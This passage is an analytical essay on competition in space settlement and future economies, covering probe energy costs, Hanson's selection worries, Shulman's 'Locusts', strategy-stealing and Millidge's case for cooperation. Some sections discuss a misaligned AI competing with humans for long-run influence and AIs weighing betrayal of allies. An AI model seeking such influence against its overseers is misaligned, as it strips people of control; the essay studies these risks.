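The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m and speed v is (γ−1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Near light speed, each small increase in speed takes much more energy. The table gives the energy per kilogram of probe as the amount of matter that would supply it if converted completely into energy. The travel times ignore the expansion of the universe.

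| Speed | Matter converted per kg of probe | Time to travel a billion light-years | Time saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.29 kg | 1,111 million years | – |
| 0.99c | 6.09 kg | 1,010 million years | 101 million years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 kg | 1,001 million years | 9 million years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 kg | 1,000.1 million years | 0.9 million years |

Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes about 4.7 times the energy and saves about 100 million years. Going on to 0.999c multiplies the energy by another 3.5 and saves less than a tenth as much time. The probe needs still more energy if it has to carry fuel for stopping. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives a formula by which even an ideal rocket needs a launch mass of 4.4 times its payload at 0.9c and 14.1 times at 0.99c. The launch energy for the same payload therefore rises about fifteenfold between those speeds.

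A civilization with no rivals would still have some reason to hurry, even if it didn't mind arriving 100 million years later, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes launched from here could reach 116 million galaxies at 0.5c, 762 million at 0.8c and 4.1 billion at 0.99c. Going faster than 0.99c would add far fewer.

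A racer would use the fuel to go faster whenever the extra speed decides who arrives first and the first to arrive keeps the target. At 0.99c, it beats a rival going at 0.9c to a galaxy a billion light-years away even if it launches 100 million years later. If the rival can also reach 0.99c, a slightly higher speed wins, so each side has a reason to keep going faster. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes an extra 4.8 kilograms of matter per kilogram of probe, which is trivial compared with the galaxy it might win. A racer would forgo the extra speed only if it was short of fuel at home, or if the rival was so far ahead or behind that going faster couldn't change the result.

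A group can sometimes win a race to settle space by delaying its launch. Sandberg imagines a group with 80% of a solar system's resources that sends probes at 0.83c to a target 200 light-years away. The probes arrive in 240 years. A weaker group that could manage only 0.55c would take 361 years, but if it first spends some time settling nearby systems and collecting their resources, it can get there in 214 years. The stronger group could have done the same, so launching immediately was a mistake, but the example fits Hanson's result that racers shouldn't launch while they are still growing fast.

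Racers can't keep increasing their speed indefinitely. At about 0.997c, oncoming gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. Thinner or better shielded probes could go faster, but they too have a limit. Sandberg calculates that reaching a γ of 100 million would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for a γ of 2. He concludes that the energy needed for speed is very small compared with the resources in reach. This is good evidence that racers would not have to burn most of the universe to go fast.

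But once everyone is flying at the limit, they can still compete by sending more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, and says they could in principle use up any amount of resources. A standard contest model from economics gives a sense of the scale. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, then each does best by spending

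V(n − 1)/n²

Two rivals together waste resources worth half the prize, and ten waste 90% of its value, but only if they have that much to use. Groups that start in one solar system can't use up a galaxy's worth of resources on their first launch, but groups that already hold galaxies could do so in a contest for the next ones. The total waste therefore depends heavily on how many times the race restarts from newly won territory.

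### One long flight or many short ones

Armstrong and Sandberg think it might start again only once or twice. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The swarm powers the launch of probes straight to every galaxy in reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. The fastest version sends 40 probes to each galaxy in case some hit dust. The version that uses the most energy, with fusion rockets at 0.8c, needs six hours of the swarm's full power. With a far more conservative 500-ton machine, that becomes 11,400 years, which is still very short by cosmic standards. On arrival, each probe builds a launcher and sends copies to the stars of its new galaxy.

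Armstrong and Sandberg object that Hanson's selection effect needs many generations. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 100 light-years takes 1,000 generations, and each one gives a faster and more ruthless variant a chance to pull ahead. Their own plan reaches nearly every star in two or three generations, so the founders' values could survive largely intact. Armstrong and Sandberg also see no tendency to waste resources along the way.

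The disagreement is partly about physics. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that nobody can build a seed that reliably crosses a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg think that, apart from collisions, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one and only takes longer. They name dust as one of the weakest points in their argument, because getting beyond our local group of galaxies would be difficult if large grains were ten times as common as they assume. If their estimate is right, Hanson's equation supports them. As the failure rate m approaches zero, the frontier's speed w approaches the seeds' speed v, and frequent stops only cause delay. Some stops could still help. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c gets 86% further if it stops to accelerate again every billion years. Going that far would take dozens of stops, far fewer than the 1,000 generations needed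 to cross a single galaxy in short hops.

Fewer generations would mean less selection during the journey, which makes Hanson's frontier of ever more extreme racers less likely but doesn't make the outcome good. Whoever launches first could fix the values of billions of galaxies at once, and Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could do this, such as a religious movement or people fleeing a government. Fear could also start the race, because a civilization that would happily leave the universe empty might still claim it to keep others from using it against them. After the probes arrive, the settlers of each galaxy could compete with one another for billions of years.

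*The Case Against The Stars*, a book by a research intern at the Center for Reducing Suffering, counts competition at the frontier among the risks to artificial minds. It argues that nobody should take irreversible steps towards settling space until we can reliably prevent such harms. One of its premises is that we can postpone settlement without giving up comparable benefits. This is plausible for a civilization without rivals, which would lose almost nothing by waiting a thousand years, given the scale of the journeys involved. In a race, however, a group that waits could lose nearly everything to one that doesn't, so the argument supports a general agreement to wait much better than it supports any one group waiting alone.

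## The reply that agents with good values can keep up

In Hanson's model of the frontier, selection favours speed, so it works against kindness only if kindness slows colonists down. Shulman argued in 2012 that kindness would hardly slow them. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich and happy lives. The "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as they can, and their territory holds much less welfare, or even misery. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range and only then start creating welfare.

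### Racing first and creating welfare later

A probe that can found a colony has to carry a great deal of information, including an AI to run the expedition, astronomical data for navigation and designs for everything it will build. Shulman supposes that this might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives after the race might add one part in a billion. They could describe what to build, or simply tell the probe to obey orders that arrive later from behind the frontier. Engines, shielding and factories probably outweigh the memory many times over, so he guesses that the extra instructions would slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

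10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years

Near light speed, that is a delay of less than four days. Dust, exploding stars and uneven distances between stops would affect arrival times far more.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race can cover only some billions of light-years. Over that distance, the Eudaimonians would lose little territory by being slower by one part in a trillion. If the race had no limit, they would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything.

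The plan also requires the instructions to stay intact during the journey. Living things make copying errors in every generation, and selection acts on the results, but computers can store several copies of the same data and compare them. If each copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the computer uses the majority value from three copies, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million billion. Comparing copies protects the instructions against accidental damage, but it wouldn't stop an AI from reinterpreting them or losing interest in them.

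Finally, Shulman argues that burning resources to expand faster gains less as space fills up. Locusts behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes whose findings make the leaders very slightly faster. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would do the same whenever a sacrifice won more territory than it used up. But burning the last galaxy in range would gain nothing, so they would keep it for happy lives.

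Hanson largely agreed, but replied that a group that starts with a large share of the frontier could end with a large share of the unburned resources only if it had a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. He also expected probes with a purpose to attract more support, since the first launches would take an enormous effort and few people would back a plan to fill space with Locusts.

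Putting off all enjoyment until the competition is over suits a race to settle space better than an economy of copied minds, because the race ends. An em could wait forever if rivals keep making copies and bidding down wages.

### How far behind they can fall

Some geometry gives the largest handicap that the Eudaimonians could bear. Suppose that the two civilizations start s light-years apart, fly at close to light speed, and keep whatever they reach first. A very distant galaxy can be up to s light-years nearer to the Eudaimonians than to the Locusts, or up to s light-years further away. Across the whole sky, these differences spread evenly between the two extremes. If the Eudaimonians lose L light-years along the way, they win only the galaxies where their lead is greater than L, so

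share of distant galaxies = ½ × (1 − L/s)

The table applies this formula to rivals that start 10 light-years apart and race to galaxies 10 billion light-years away.

| Handicap of the Eudaimonians | Light-years lost | Share of the most distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed lower by one part in a trillion | 0.01 | 49.95% |
| Speed lower by one part in 10 billion | 1 | 45% |
| Launch one year late | about 1 | 45% |
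| Speed lower by one part in a billion | 10 | 0% |
| Launch ten years late | about 10 | 0% |

The Eudaimonians can therefore tolerate a speed penalty of up to about one part in a billion, a thousand times Shulman's estimate, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weight of the instructions. It is much more sensitive to the launch date, because spending a year deciding what to do with the universe would lose them about a hundred times as much territory as the weight of the instructions would.

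Rivals that start from the same place don't have this margin. This case is more relevant to our descendants, who would all start from one solar system. No galaxy is nearer to the Eudaimonians than to the Locusts, so the Locusts reach every galaxy first, though only by four days. If random mishaps typically shift each arrival by about a year, a group that is four days behind still wins 49.7% of the contests, but a group that launches ten years late wins almost none. The factions could also divide launches or targets in advance, which would work as long as each side respected the other's claims.

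Shulman asked how much good the future would contain, and noted that an even split without waste could be half as good as a complete victory for the Eudaimonians. This is less reassuring about suffering, because if the Locusts' territory is full of misery, halving that territory would still leave an astronomical amount of it.

The race itself might also cause suffering. One of Shulman's readers asked what would follow if probes could feel, and running out of energy was something like starvation for them. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if their control software felt as bad as it possibly could, he thinks the happy lives created later would far outweigh its suffering. This answer works for people who think happiness can make up for suffering. Those who don't would have to ask whether the Locusts would have caused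 more suffering with the same resources.

### Patience and selfishness

In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended this reasoning beyond space travel. He argued that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. A sensible altruist wouldn't spend everything on making people happy now while the selfish rival expanded unchecked.

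History seems to favour the selfish, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals follow short-term drives rather than plan backwards from distant goals, so the animals that spread were the ones whose drives happened to spread them. Organizations are somewhat similar. Those that value growth for its own sake grow easily, while those that want growth as a means to some other end struggle to expand without compromising that end. The second explanation is that parents and founders can't reliably pass on their values. A charitable foundation has to hire new staff, and over the generations its aims drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Agents that could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values would escape both problems.

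Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Suppose two investors have equal fortunes and both earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of his fortune each year and the other spends 1%, so their fortunes grow by about 1% and 4%. After a century, the ratio between them is

(1.04/1.01)^100 ≈ 18.7

The patient investor ends up nearly 19 times as rich, whether his goals are altruistic or selfish. Christiano expects the same pattern in politics and family size, because people who care about the distant future will do more to shape it. In a thousand years, the most influential people would be the heirs of people who care today about that future.

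Whether this is good news depends on what patient people want. Christiano believes that most selfish wishes concern the near future, and that people are more generous about the distant future, partly because they reason about it in ways that earn them approval. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes would be worse, by his own values, than one he shaped himself, perhaps by a factor of ten but probably not by a factor of a thousand. He admits that he bases this mostly on academics and intellectuals. His guess also covers only how much good the future would contain. A future with a tenth of the possible good could include a great deal of suffering or none.

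In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that altruists who plan ahead might survive, but he expects them to remain a minority. Much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and stronger competition could eliminate them. Selfish people can be patient too, especially if they or their children expect to live for billions of years. Tomasik also doubts that a very long horizon helps much in winning power. Companies and rich individuals already have great political influence, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. If control of advanced AI became the way to shape the future, wealthy egoists would invest in it.

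The investor example supports his point about long-lived egoists, since money grows at the same rate whatever its owner plans to do with it. But it weakens his doubt about long horizons, because patient investors don't need a clever strategy for displacing anyone. They only need to spend less and have some assurance that nobody will take their savings. Patience is therefore a reason to expect some altruists to last, but not to win, because it gives them no advantage over a company that reinvests all its profits, even if its managers never think more than ten years ahead.

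Tomasik guesses that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will stay roughly as it is among today's elites, where a few people are fairly altruistic and many are mostly self-serving. He also expects values to shift unpredictably even without selection, as they do now. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because people can often construct equally convincing ones for the opposite conclusion. That caution applies as much to the evolutionary worry as to Christiano's reply. But today's balance does little to protect farmed animals, so a future that preserved it could still go very badly for minds without power.

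### Copying a rival's strategy

The idea that good agents can imitate ruthless ones is now called strategy-stealing. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a contest between humans and an AI whose aims conflict with theirs. He assumes that for every strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that would gain them about as much. Their influence must be "flexible", meaning they can use it later for whatever they decide they want. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

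The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some two-player games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, but they can't both win. The proof works because the players have the same options and an extra move never hurts. Agents with different values may not have the same options, since one may be unwilling to do what the other does. Christiano wrote in the discussion below his essay that he meant the idea as a premise for other arguments.

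In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that people often confuse the claim that humans can gain a fair share of influence with the claim that a fair share leads to a good outcome. Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Dai argued that an AI assistant that respected its owner's mistaken wishes would do worse than a rival AI that pursued its own goal without such limits. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't have to choose the methods. Instead of telling the assistant to start a car company, she could tell it to make money and keep her in control of it. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

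In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished the values that direct work from the worker who does it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. He expects machines to outdo biological humans at almost every job, but human values could remain competitive if people had machines working for them. Similarly, kind owners in an economy of copied minds could stay rich by running the most productive workforce available. But if the most productive workforce is miserable, that is the one they have to run. Kind agents could then keep their share of the world, but they might not make it any less miserable until the competition ended.

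This is one of several ways in which Carlsmith thinks strategy-stealing could fail. The most competitive methods might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which would put agents that object to them at a disadvantage. He doesn't think the success of liberal societies over about a century rules this out, because it is a small sample of all possible political arrangements. Good agents may also refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and they may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans. They may spend effort ensuring that their successors share their values, while a rival that doesn't care can copy and redesign itself freely. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An agent that never asks whether it is making a mistake can also act sooner than one that does.

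These handicaps differ a lot in size. Protecting ten billion humans would be a heavy burden for a small group but a trivial one for a civilization that held a galaxy. Checking a successor's values would probably also be a trivial burden for a large civilization, if one check is enough for billions of copies. A rule against useful but cruel methods doesn't become less of a handicap as a civilization grows, because it applies to everything the civilization builds. Hesitation is also a serious handicap in a race where the first to arrive keeps what is there.

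### What makes Locusts different

Carlsmith contrasts the Locust, which would burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, with another imaginary villain, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs matter for its paperclips, so it would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it would welcome the kind of treaty that a Locust has no reason to sign.

The contest model that shows how much racers might waste on extra probes also gives an idea of how much this matters. If a Eudaimonian and a rival compete for a galaxy, and the rival spends a fraction y of what the galaxy is worth, the most that the Eudaimonian can expect to gain after its own costs, as a fraction of that worth, is

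(1 − √y)²

A rival that wants to use the galaxy does best by spending a quarter of what the galaxy is worth, which leaves the Eudaimonian with an expected gain of 25% of the galaxy's worth. Against a Locust that spends half the galaxy's worth, the gain falls to about 9%. If the Locust is willing to spend as much as the galaxy is worth, the Eudaimonian does best to stay out. But Locusts can only spend what they already have. One that spends a galaxy's worth of resources to win a galaxy is no richer for the next contest, so extreme waste would also hold back its growth.

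Nobody knows whether competition would ever produce such an agent. Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can pick any values he likes for the rival. Some possible set of values very likely has an advantage over good ones, but the actual competitors may never include an agent that holds it. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, the values that help an agent win a race to a galaxy need not be the ones that best help it hold the galaxy afterwards.

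Carlsmith still thinks competition steadily pushes agents towards becoming Locusts. Agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an edge over those that treat it as a means, so competition could produce partial Locusts long before it produced a complete one. He also expects Locusts to be highly intelligent in most cases, since they would have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, a world of Locusts would contain a lot of consciousness. He mentions this as a reason such a world might be less bleak than people fear. That seems right if they fear a future without consciousness, but it gives people who fear a miserable future more reason for concern, because conscious Locusts could suffer.

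### Guesses about the size of the loss

Very few people have put a number on what Locusts would cost. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives an 80% chance that space strongly favours defence, so that whoever reaches resources first can hold them cheaply. On that view, letting Locusts compete without any restriction would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The calculation seems to be

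0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

This treats the loss as zero if defence is easy and total if it isn't. But even if defence is easy, racers can still burn resources before they arrive. Easy defence would also protect the Locusts' territory, so anyone who later wanted to rescue the minds there would have to defeat a strong defender. A 20% loss of value could therefore come with a much larger risk of extreme suffering.

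Another comment on the talk describes two more ways strategy-stealing could fail, and suggests that they could destroy about as much value as Locusts would. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to light speed and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, owning most of the universe would not protect anyone. The other is a race to launch probes, which would put agents who want to think first at a disadvantage. The geometry supports this concern, since an agent 10 light-years from its rival can lose a tenth of its territory by waiting one year.

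### Why concern for suffering may be a special handicap

It is easier to put off creating happy lives, as the Eudaimonians can, than to put off avoiding suffering. Buhler has developed this objection in a series of essays about the values of future civilizations. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler 2023) starts from the claim that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations with the most resources will tend to have those values. For example, someone who loves spreading for its own sake will settle more of space than someone who worries about polluting it.

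This selection could act between civilizations or among the members of one. Buhler thinks it would be far stronger within a civilization, where there is much more room for it, unless something fixes the civilization's values early. He calls his claim trivially true but doesn't know how strong the effect is. Some of his readers doubt that it is large. One notes that strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, with the winners gaining more influence in each round. Another points out that if good engines let everyone travel near light speed, mildly expansionist civilizations will spread almost as fast as fanatical ones.

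In a later essay, Buhler applies the idea to suffering. He defines an agent's "disvalue penalty" as how much bad, by its own standards, it would have to cause to achieve the most good it can. His example compares people with "humane values", who like pleasure and dislike suffering, with "positive utilitarians", who like pleasure and don't mind suffering. If rapid expansion causes x units of suffering for every 10 units of good, the humane group's penalty is x/10 and the positive utilitarians' is zero, even though their expansion causes just as much suffering.

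A penalty above zero gives the humane group a reason to slow down. Suppose x is 2 and the group's rivals start 10 light-years away. If it launches at once, it wins half the territory and gets a net value of 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4. If it first spends a year finding methods that halve the suffering, its share falls to 45%, but its net value rises to 0.45 × (10 − 1) = 4.05. Waiting is slightly better by its own values, so it waits and ends up with less territory. Positive utilitarians gain nothing by waiting, so they launch at once. If x were above 10, the humane group would see expansion as a net harm and might never expand. Buhler calls this effect the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse", because it leaves space to agents that care about creating good things and not about preventing bad ones.

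Shulman responds that the humane group could expand first and deal with suffering later. Buhler replies that some problems can't be left until later. An expanding civilization might rely on software whose parts suffer as they work, and a humane group would have to find alternatives first. It would also have to prepare for conflicts before meeting its rivals. Because it has more to lose if someone corrupts its values, it would devote more resources to protecting them from the start. Buhler adds that people who worry about suffering today tend to be sceptical of settling space, and that they may mind the suffering they cause more than the suffering they fail to prevent.

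The suffering software is his best example, because agents that don't care about suffering have no reason to avoid it. Preparing for conflict is a weaker one, since a war would also deprive positive utilitarians of much of what they want. The software problem hurts the humane group less if there is another way to do the same work. A reader of Buhler's first essay compares technological progress to climbing a mountain. A civilization that refuses to create suffering can take a different path if many lead to the summit, but if the only path runs through suffering, it will fall under the power of civilizations that don't refuse.

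Caring about suffering can also be a reason to hurry. In the example above, a rival gains 5% of the territory if the humane group waits a year. If the rival would cause more than 11 units of suffering where the humane group would cause 2, the delay increases total suffering even though it makes the humane group's expansion kinder. An agent that wanted the least suffering overall would then launch immediately. The curse mainly affects agents that refuse to cause suffering themselves, whatever happens elsewhere. This is why Buhler's remark about causing suffering and failing to prevent it is important to his case.

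Buhler considers whether humane people could join the positive utilitarians' project and push for caution from within. He expects them to try, but thinks the project would gradually get rid of anyone who slowed it down, until the only humane members left were those who didn't push very hard. He accepts that the same selection would also work against positive utilitarians, who want to do something with space besides seize it, but he thinks the effect on them is much weaker because they can put off what they want until the race is over.

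He remains deeply uncertain about how much the curse matters. If it does matter, he argues, people who care about suffering should work on preventing it now, because those who later control most of the resources may have little interest in doing so. While nobody is able to launch, groups can spend a year on research without losing territory. Having methods ready before the race begins also gives humane groups less reason to delay, and if the methods require few enough resources, even agents that care very little about suffering might use them.

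## The reply that competition breeds cooperation and tolerable lives

Shulman and Christiano defend agents who put off living well until a contest is over. In an economy of copied minds the contest might never end, so anyone hopeful about that economy needs a reason to think life would be bearable during the contest. Hanson's reason is that competition would select people who like the lives available to them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further and argues that human kindness came from competition.

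### Hanson's case for the lives of ems

Hanson expects the most copied people to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and unusually free of neurosis, and more likely than average to be married and religious. He expects most to be at the mental age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more, and older ems to be calmer and more trusting than young ones. In the book's chapter on evaluating the em world, he argues that it does well even on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people are happier.

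He also expects poverty to hurt less. In a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, he says that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhaustion. Most would have at least modestly challenging jobs, and excellent entertainment when they weren't working. Since nearly everyone would be poor, few would feel the shame of having less than their neighbours. They could also afford to retire by running more slowly. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that slows to a thousandth of its working speed needs about a thousandth of the money.

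These are real advantages over most human poverty. The link between productivity and happiness is weaker support, because productive people today also earn more and enjoy more respect, and an em economy would remove most of that difference. Selection would also favour willingness rather than pleasure, because an investor needs a copy that agrees to exist and then works well. A happy worker would do, but so would a dutiful one who gets little joy from life and would be ashamed to quit. Ems in Hanson's scenario usually have a right to suicide, which protects those willing to use it, but lineages that would never use it have an advantage over those that might.

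Scott Alexander, reviewing the book, doubted that ems would keep many of their human traits under competition. He expected engineers to suppress sexual desire almost at once, and to drug ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. People whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities they would miss if they stayed focused. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate allies, and love and sex help to keep relationships going. Hanson therefore expects engineers to repair and repurpose these traits. He thinks an em economy would have demand for many copies of Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, pretty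 much as he is.

Hanson limits this defence to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. One of his readers argued that the incentive to tinker with ems would be strong, because an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and its designers could collect 5% of that industry's wages until someone did better. So people would keep searching for changes, though nobody knows what they would find, and the most profitable change might just as easily remove boredom as joy.

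### Whether owners would use pain

Bryan Caplan asked why the owners of ems wouldn't motivate them with pain. Hanson answered that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He compares ems to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by fear of pain. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't, built a bomb quickly under threat of death. He also argued that slave-owners couldn't tell how much each slave was able to produce, so a high quota forced them to punish many people who were doing their best. An em-owner with a million copies of one person would have a much better idea of what to demand.

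Hanson's earlier point that slavery would barely pay depends on whether pain makes skilled minds more productive when they can't leave. Suppose hardware costs 100 a day, and a free em produces work worth 110 and earns that much. An owner who pays for the hardware instead of the wage saves only 10. But if terror raised the em's output by 30%, the owner would gain another 33, and slave-owners could outbid everyone else for hardware. A single bomb project is weak evidence that pain has this effect, especially since its scientists may have had other reasons to work hard.

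### Accepting that values change

Hanson doesn't describe the em world as a paradise. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked readers to rate it from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of going further, and Econlib reports that he lowered this only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan was appalled, but the small drop is consistent with Hanson's view that ems would be our descendants even without human bodies.

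Hanson accepts that our descendants' values would change as well. Our ancestors' values changed as their world did, and he is grateful for the result. If our descendants came to communicate mostly by text and lost interest in music, he wouldn't take desperate risks to prevent it. He expects competition eventually to produce descendants who value reproduction directly and abstractly, after which their values would not need to change again.

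He finds the history of life reassuring, because animals have had brains for at least half a billion years and he judges that their lives have been worth living on average. Tomasik, by contrast, holds Darwinian competition responsible for all the suffering in the world. Animals' struggle to stay alive can't settle whether their lives are worth living, because selection favours the struggle whether or not a life contains more pleasure than pain. Music is also an easy case because losing a taste for it harms nobody, while losing the capacity to be troubled by another creature's pain could harm a great many.

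Hanson admits that facts alone may not persuade everyone. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group as the summary of Bostrom's book mentioned earlier, quotes his advice to people who are inclined to disown such descendants. He asks them first to try to see the new era as its typical residents do. If they still reject it, he can't confidently say they are wrong.

### Small losses and postponed fun

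In 2017, the investor Peter McCluskey replied to the fear that evolution would remove from ems whatever makes people matter. He considered two extreme cases. In one, what matters disappears in a single step, as it might if uploading a brain destroyed its consciousness. In the other, what matters consists of a million small features, and an em can give up any one of them to get twice as much of all the others.

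The second case worries him more because each trade looks beneficial. An em with k features left goes from k units of what it values to 2(k − 1), which is a gain whenever k is greater than 2, so it would keep trading until it had almost no features left. McCluskey finds a little consolation in the last step, where ems no longer have a selfish incentive to give anything up.

McCluskey worries less about Bostrom's scenario of all work and no fun. He suspects that work is unpleasant largely because careers demand longer-term planning than our minds evolved for, and he would gladly alter his own mind to make such planning more comfortable. He also expects the work to end. Once a civilization has turned the matter around it into the best possible computers and launched its probes, it has no good reason to work more and can devote its resources to fun. As in Shulman's plan for the Eudaimonians,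 the taste for fun has to survive a long period in which it gives no competitive advantage. Hostile neighbours could also make the work endless. McCluskey guesses that this would happen at only a few borders, but he has no compelling argument that it wouldn't be more common.

McCluskey suggests that a society might tolerate ems without the valued features until they made up about 1% of the population, then suppress them. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how large their advantage is. If they multiply by 1% more than everyone else in each generation, they need about 240 generations to go from 1% of the population to 10%. If they double each generation while the rest of the population stays the same size, they need only three or four. He expects changes to existing ems to bring small advantages, which would leave plenty of time. But a society also has to notice what it is losing, and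 he worries more when that is hard to measure, as happiness is. Farming may have made people less happy for thousands of years, and preventing that would have taken unusual global coordination.

### Kindness as a competitive strategy

Hanson and McCluskey mostly argue that human traits could survive competition. Beren Millidge argues that competition produced these traits, in the December 2025 talk that also introduced the "super-minds" described earlier. Humans evolved under harsh Malthusian conditions. If such conditions could produce creatures who value love and fairness, he argues, the theory that these conditions destroy everything of value must contain a mistake.

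Millidge first questions whether competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete intensely in a mostly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism can't spend the same energy on two abilities, so species specialize, and each species creates openings for more. A successful type also tends to lose its advantage as it spreads, because other species gain more by evolving to counter it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

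It could change the outcome of the earlier example, in which one type grows at 3% a period and the other at 2%. Suppose the faster type's one-point lead shrinks by 0.02 points for every 1% of the world it holds. The lead then disappears at a share of 50%, and the faster type stops there instead of continuing to 99%. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over. This effect is a good reason to doubt that one ruthless type would take everything, but variety doesn't make lives better. Rarity can protect cruel types as well as kind ones, and many of the openings in an ecosystem are for parasites and predators.

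Millidge explains kindness by arguing that a group usually beats individuals who fight alone, so whatever holds a group together is useful in competition. Affection helps members form alliances, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Even envy helps, by discouraging differences in power so large that one member can ignore the rest. Cultures build on these drives to produce ideals such as charity and honour, and social arrangements such as liberal democracy. Alexander counts spare resources among the things that have protected human values, but Millidge thinks they mostly allow values to drift at random, usually for the worse. Because many other mammals have something like friendship and play, he thinks societies of AIs might develop similar values.

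The game known as the prisoner's dilemma shows when cooperation pays. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single meeting, cheating always pays more. But suppose that after each meeting there is a probability w of another, and that a victim never cooperates again. Cooperation then pays at least as well as cheating when

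3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), so w ≥ 1/2

Millidge names six conditions under which he would expect cooperative values to evolve, and considers how AIs might alter them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What might differ among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | Some AIs could become far more powerful than others |
| Gains from working together | Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to trade | An AI that wants only paperclips may have little to offer one that wants only staplers |
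| A need to prevent cheating and deception | Many human values exist to deter cheats | AIs that could read each other's minds might make cheating impossible, and those values could fade |
| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward honesty and punish betrayal | AIs would probably remember more than humans do |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs could share their internal states directly |
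| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | An AI might calculate in each case whether betrayal pays |

AIs might also merge, and then the theory of cooperation between separate agents would no longer apply. But several of the changes in the table would make cooperation easier. For example, an AI that expects to live indefinitely can't count on a last round in which to cheat without consequences. Cooperation can survive even a large difference in power, because an agent stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others together.

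Millidge also hopes that large coalitions would need values with broad appeal, since an agent that has no interest in paperclips won't join a coalition devoted to them. A reader replied that an AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could agree to merge into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both sides could gain. Such a coalition would reflect its members' bargaining power, whether or not their aims were decent.

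The same reader distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies when the benefit ends. This is true even if it usually follows a rule of thumb, because people and AIs can revise such rules quickly. Evolution made human affection much harder to discard. The motive matters to someone who is being treated well only when circumstances change. In a companion essay, Millidge calls his thinking about these futures highly speculative and accepts that competition could push even well-designed AIs away from human interests.

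### What a world of power-seekers might contain

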